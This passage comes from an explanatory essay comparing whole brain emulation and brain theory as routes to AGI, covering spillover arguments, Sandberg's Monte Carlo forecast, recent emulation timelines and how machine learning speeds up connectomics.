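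Some critics of emulation research have recently made a stronger version of the spillover argument, which depends less on understanding how the brain works. Before a project can copy a whole brain, it must be able to copy a piece of cortex, or the way one kind of synapse learns. An AI company could connect such a piece to a trained network and keep it if the network performed better, even if nobody understood why.

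The critics expect useful pieces to appear early because some parts of the brain are much harder to copy than others. Cells lie at different depths, and processes last anywhere from milliseconds to days. Researchers will probably copy the easy parts years before the hard ones. They may also be tempted to fill the gaps by using machine learning to train the missing parts until the model performs well. Such a model would be more capable but less like a brain, and AI developers could copy the method.

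This version avoids a problem with Bostrom's, which is that a working copy of some brain tissue might not reveal any principles. Jonas and Kording could not extract a microprocessor's principles even with a perfect simulation of it. But the newer version assumes that a piece of brain is useful outside the brain it came from. The robotics study that put a worm's wiring in the middle of a controller is weak evidence for this assumption, because the trained networks on either side could have adapted to many other circuits.

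Few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. The critics say this is because neuroscience has not got very far. They may be right, but the record would look the same if partial knowledge of the brain were not much use to AI developers.

Theory can help simulation too, as it did when Lappalainen's team trained its fly model on the real circuit's task.

### A sudden jump or gradual progress

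AI will improve gradually if work on emulation keeps producing useful results, but the finished emulation could be a shock if the work produces nothing useful until the end. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who both study the future of AI, discussed this in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), part of Grace's online series on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Grace observed that technology nearly always improves in small steps. Emulation might be different because its builders would in effect be stealing a finished technology. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people could get better at picking locks for years without gaining any nanotechnology, and then get all of it at once.

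Christiano replied that there is more of a continuum between learning principles from brains and copying them in detail. As people understood more, they could reduce the computing power an emulation needed, reproduce some human abilities and improve other kinds of AI, all before an emulation became cheap enough to replace human workers generally. He still thought emulation was unusually likely to cause a big jump, but that the same reasoning made emulation itself somewhat unlikely, since accelerating AI progress from studying the brain would probably come first.

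Grace then changed her analogy to many locked boxes, which people could open by combining lock-picking with their own knowledge of nanotechnology. She accepted the continuum but still expected a jump wherever a large part of the result came from copying. She counted something like a hundredfold improvement on a relevant measure in a short time as a jump in AI. A new tallest building is usually about 10 per cent taller than the last.

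Forecasters disagreed mainly about how useful an incomplete copy of a brain would be. Shiu's fly model suggests that one can be useful, since a crude copy of the wiring was enough to predict feeding responses. Blue Brain's largest cortex model had far more neurons but did nothing that an AI developer could use. Neither result shows whether an incomplete copy would help produce general intelligence, which may depend on many regions working together in a way that a feeding reflex does not.

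### What would block the spillover

Christiano described one way the spillover might not happen. Imaging and computing might become good enough to run an emulation while neuroscientists still understand the brain very badly. There are already signs of this, because maps of large brains are becoming feasible much sooner than recordings of all their cells. But to run an emulation from a map, someone would also have to learn the rules that govern each type of cell, perhaps from small animals, and apply them to a human brain without learning much about its circuits. Koene's argument about checking a model of the hippocampus suggests that this would be difficult.

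The order in which researchers solve the parts also matters. If they model fast electrical signals first and long-term learning last, their intermediate models will be unable to form memories or pick up skills. AI developers would have little use for such models, because they already have systems that process information well over short periods. The part they could use, long-term learning, would arrive only shortly before the finished emulation.

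Spillover also requires AI developers to want to use findings about the brain. If their own learning algorithms are already better than the brain's, findings about how the brain learns will interest mainly neuroscientists.

Secrecy is the least promising barrier. A human emulation would need a huge team working for many years, and people change jobs and talk. Even just knowing that a method works would help competitors.

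### Forecasts of emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made the most explicit forecast. A Monte Carlo model picks random values for the uncertain quantities, calculates the result, and repeats this many times, in this case 100,000. In each run, emulation arrives when the last of three requirements is met:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

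For hardware, the program picks a level of detail, usually close to the detailed electrical behaviour of cells, which determines the computing power *C* that the emulation needs. It also picks a budget *B* between $1 million and $1 billion. The hardware is ready in the first year *t* in which

M(t) × B ≥ C

where *M(t)* is the computing power that a dollar buys, taken from an S-shaped curve fitted to past data. Serious work on brain-scale scanning starts at a random time in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning usually succeeds about ten years after that. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

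Among the runs that reached emulation, a quarter did so before 2053, half before 2064 and three quarters before 2080, while only 2.4 per cent succeeded before 2040. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Hanson objected that an earlier version of the model, which had a median of 2059, used an S-shaped curve that makes the cost of computing soon reach a floor. Sandberg also tried a simple exponential curve, which has no floor, but the median moved later, to 2115, because the exponential followed the slow long-term trend in computing and missed the faster progress after 2000.

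The most likely bottleneck also depends on which data on computing costs the model uses. With the data from the earlier version, neuroscience arrived last in 51 per cent of cases and hardware in only 32 per cent. The model is therefore a poor guide to what will delay emulation. Sandberg says that its inputs are his guesses, and it assumes that someone can solve the problem of interpreting a scan.

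The model also bears on Grace's question about a jump. If sufficient hardware comes last, emulations of small animals will give people plenty of warning, and the first human emulation will be expensive to run. If the necessary neuroscience comes last, computers may already be cheap enough to run many emulations at once, and the breakthrough could come after most people have stopped paying attention to the field.

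More recent forecasts predict several different things:

| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | A human emulation, if one is ever possible | Median 2064 |
| State of Brain Emulation Report, summary | Emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's | Possibly within the decade |
| Schons, 2026 | The same | In three to eight years |
| Schons, 2026 | A mouse emulation | In the 2030s, or ten years later |
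| Schons, 2026 | A human emulation, not of a particular person | By the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Eon Systems, March 2026 | A mouse emulation | Within two years |
| Allen Institute, May 2026 | A human emulation | Probably in a few decades |

The forecasts from the 2025 report, Schons and the Allen Institute are not independent. Schons led the report, Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote it, and the institute repeats the figure of three to eight years for flies and zebrafish. Their agreement is therefore little more evidence than a single forecast would be, although Schons based his on dozens of conversations with experts as well as on technology trends.

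These forecasts also depend on funding that nobody has promised. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the report's summary, puts the cost of an insect-scale project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

The forecast dates for a human emulation are not necessarily dates for AGI either, because a model can meet the report's minimum standard for emulation without being able to learn.

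Eon's schedule is much faster than anyone else's. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. A US National Institutes of Health programme started in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033. Schons is more optimistic and sees a path to a full mouse map in about five years, but Eon plans to finish its emulation before then. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* compares Eon's schedule with the nine years that researchers spent mapping part of a mouse's visual system.

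Eon might still announce a mouse emulation on time if it used averages for most of the wiring, as the team that simulated mouse cortex on Fugaku did. Whether the result counted as an emulation would depend on the definition. After Eon's announcement about its fly, Carboncopies, the foundation Koene co-founded, called for agreed definitions and criteria for success.

Hanson is the best-known forecaster who expects emulation to come first. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that he expects it within a century and, as of 2024, before other forms of cheap AGI. It also lists him among those who think AGI in general may be more than a century away, so his forecast reflects pessimism about other AI at least as much as optimism about emulation. The same page reports that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come from something other than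 emulation.

### The missing date for a brain theory

Forecasts of a complete brain theory are much vaguer. Bostrom gave no date. In 2010, Kurzweil allowed two decades, until about 2030, for understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. Those principles would be far less than a complete theory, which would explain what every part computes and how the parts produce general intelligence.

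Without a date for the theory, a forecast of emulation says almost nothing about which route will finish first. Suppose Sandberg's distribution is right, emulation does eventually arrive, and a theory's completion date tells us nothing about emulation's. Then

chance that the theory comes first = chance that emulation has not arrived by the theory's date

A complete theory of the brain would have a 75 per cent chance of being first if it were finished in 2053, but only a 25 per cent chance if it took until 2080. Few people could honestly say which of those years is more likely.

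The assumption that the dates are unrelated is also wrong if there is any spillover. Good maps and recordings would bring both dates forward, so if emulation comes early, the theory probably will too. Anyone forecasting the order would have to estimate both dates and how strongly they are linked.

Sandberg explains why such a forecast may be impossible. People predict how long a project will take by looking at similar projects, but they cannot tell which projects resemble interpreting brain scans until they have learned a lot about the problem. By then it is too late for the comparison to help. Forecasting a theory of the whole brain is even harder. Engineers can count the neurons they have traced and the dollars each one cost, but nobody can measure how much of a brain theory exists, so emulation may look closer partly because its progress is easier to count.

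### A faster competitor

As of late 2026, machine learning is far ahead of both routes. Large language models hold conversations and write software, and no model built from a brain's wiring or from a theory of the whole brain can do either. If successors to large language models become AGI first, the relative speed of the two brain-based routes will not affect when AGI arrives.

Forecasts already favoured other AI over emulation in 2014, when Bostrom cited a survey of AI researchers that gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, 14 years before Sandberg's median for emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo whose author used the language model Claude extensively for estimates and writing, puts AGI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. The author agrees with Schons's dates for emulation and concludes that emulation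 is unlikely to come first. The memo attributes this view to essentially everyone who has thought about the matter, which overstates the consensus, since Hanson disagrees.

An AGI could then help finish an emulation, but the memo estimates that this would still take at least six months and probably over a year. Technicians need weeks to prepare the tissue, cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, and a careful team would test the whole process on a mouse before scanning a person. These estimates are guesses because no AGI exists yet. A theory doesn't require scanning an entire human brain, so an AGI might complete one sooner, although it would still need experiments on living animals to choose between rival theories.

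### Faster maps and slower theories

Even without AGI, machine learning is speeding up both routes, though not equally. The largest gains so far are in mapping. Google's *5 amazing visuals* credits AI with letting connectomics projects grow exponentially, and gives the male fruit fly as an example. Google has an interest in this claim because it makes some of the software, but the fall in proofreading time supports it. Tracing neurons suits machine learning unusually well because people have already checked thousands of examples that a program can learn from.

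A faster step does not speed up the whole project by the same amount. If a share *p* of the time goes on steps that software makes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, including about five years of imaging with 20 electron microscopes. If the other 12 years were all proofreading, done after the imaging, PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement in proofreading would make the whole project only 3.3 times faster. Even instant proofreading would make it only 3.4 times faster. Any further speedup would require more microscopes or faster imaging.

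Schons makes the same point about emulation as a whole. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the work involves handling tissue, where chemical and physical processes limit the speed, and using laboratory skills that take people years to learn.

Inferring how cells behave from their structure is also a task for machine learning, but the training data is scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues describe datasets that combine the structure and activity of the same animal's brain as exceptionally rare. For one of the best, researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva while it performed behavioural tasks, then imaged the same brain under an electron microscope. Schons reports that this took hundreds of attempts and that such zebrafish work has cost more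 than $10 million since 2019. When he wrote, people were still proofreading the map. A network will need data from many more animals to learn general rules for neurons.

AI researchers have invented many learning algorithms that brain theorists can compare with brain circuits, such as the actor-critic method that Yamakawa matched to the basal ganglia, and theorists can also use digital twins. However, there is no collection of correct brain theories to train a network on.

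Machine learning probably helps simulation more than theory for now. The advantage is smaller than the progress in brain mapping suggests, because theorists can use the same maps and simulation builders still lack the data to turn them into working models. Success in machine learning also gives companies less reason to pay for either route, since they can get better AI by improving the networks they already have.

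### Emulation as a hedge

In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) favours funding emulation in case current improvements in AI run out. Koene starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who estimated that AI developers would increase their effective computing power about 100,000-fold in four years, but largely through gains they could make only once. Companies can hardly spend more than $100 billion to $1 trillion on a single computing cluster. Engineers can switch from general-purpose to specialised AI chips only once, and researchers will use up the easiest improvements to algorithms. If this does not produce AGI by the early 2030s, Aschenbrenner expects much slower progress afterwards.

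Koene argues that AGI would then depend on new ideas, some of which may have to come from the human brain, so it makes sense to start looking for them now. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because neuroscientists often study one region or mechanism at a time. He thinks the brain's advantage may lie in how its different algorithms work together, which would let it do things no single algorithm could do with any amount of computing power. With a model of circuits from a scanned brain, researchers could also follow one thought from beginning to end and test what causes each step, instead of relying on correlations. He cites Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment in support of this.

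Koene is therefore counting on the same spillover from emulation research to AI that critics of emulation fear. His hedge could work even if nobody ever finished a human emulation, as long as the research produced ideas that AI developers could use. But if Aschenbrenner is right, developers will need those ideas in the early 2030s, when the best emulation will probably be of a fly or a young fish. Such a model might show how a small brain coordinates its parts but reveal little about how people learn.

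The hedge is at least cheap, since an insect-scale project would cost $100 million to $300 million, or 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the cost of a $100 billion computing cluster. The 2026 memo on the AI transition estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring a human emulation forward by only about a week. But that estimate assumes AGI has arrived and can do most of the remaining work, whereas Koene wants the hedge in case AGI hasn't arrived.

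Brain emulation is an imperfect hedge against a stall in machine learning because it depends partly on the same technology. In a stall, PATHFINDER and similar tools would still work, but emulation researchers could no longer count on software to keep cutting the cost of brain maps, or to learn from a few small animals how human neurons behave.
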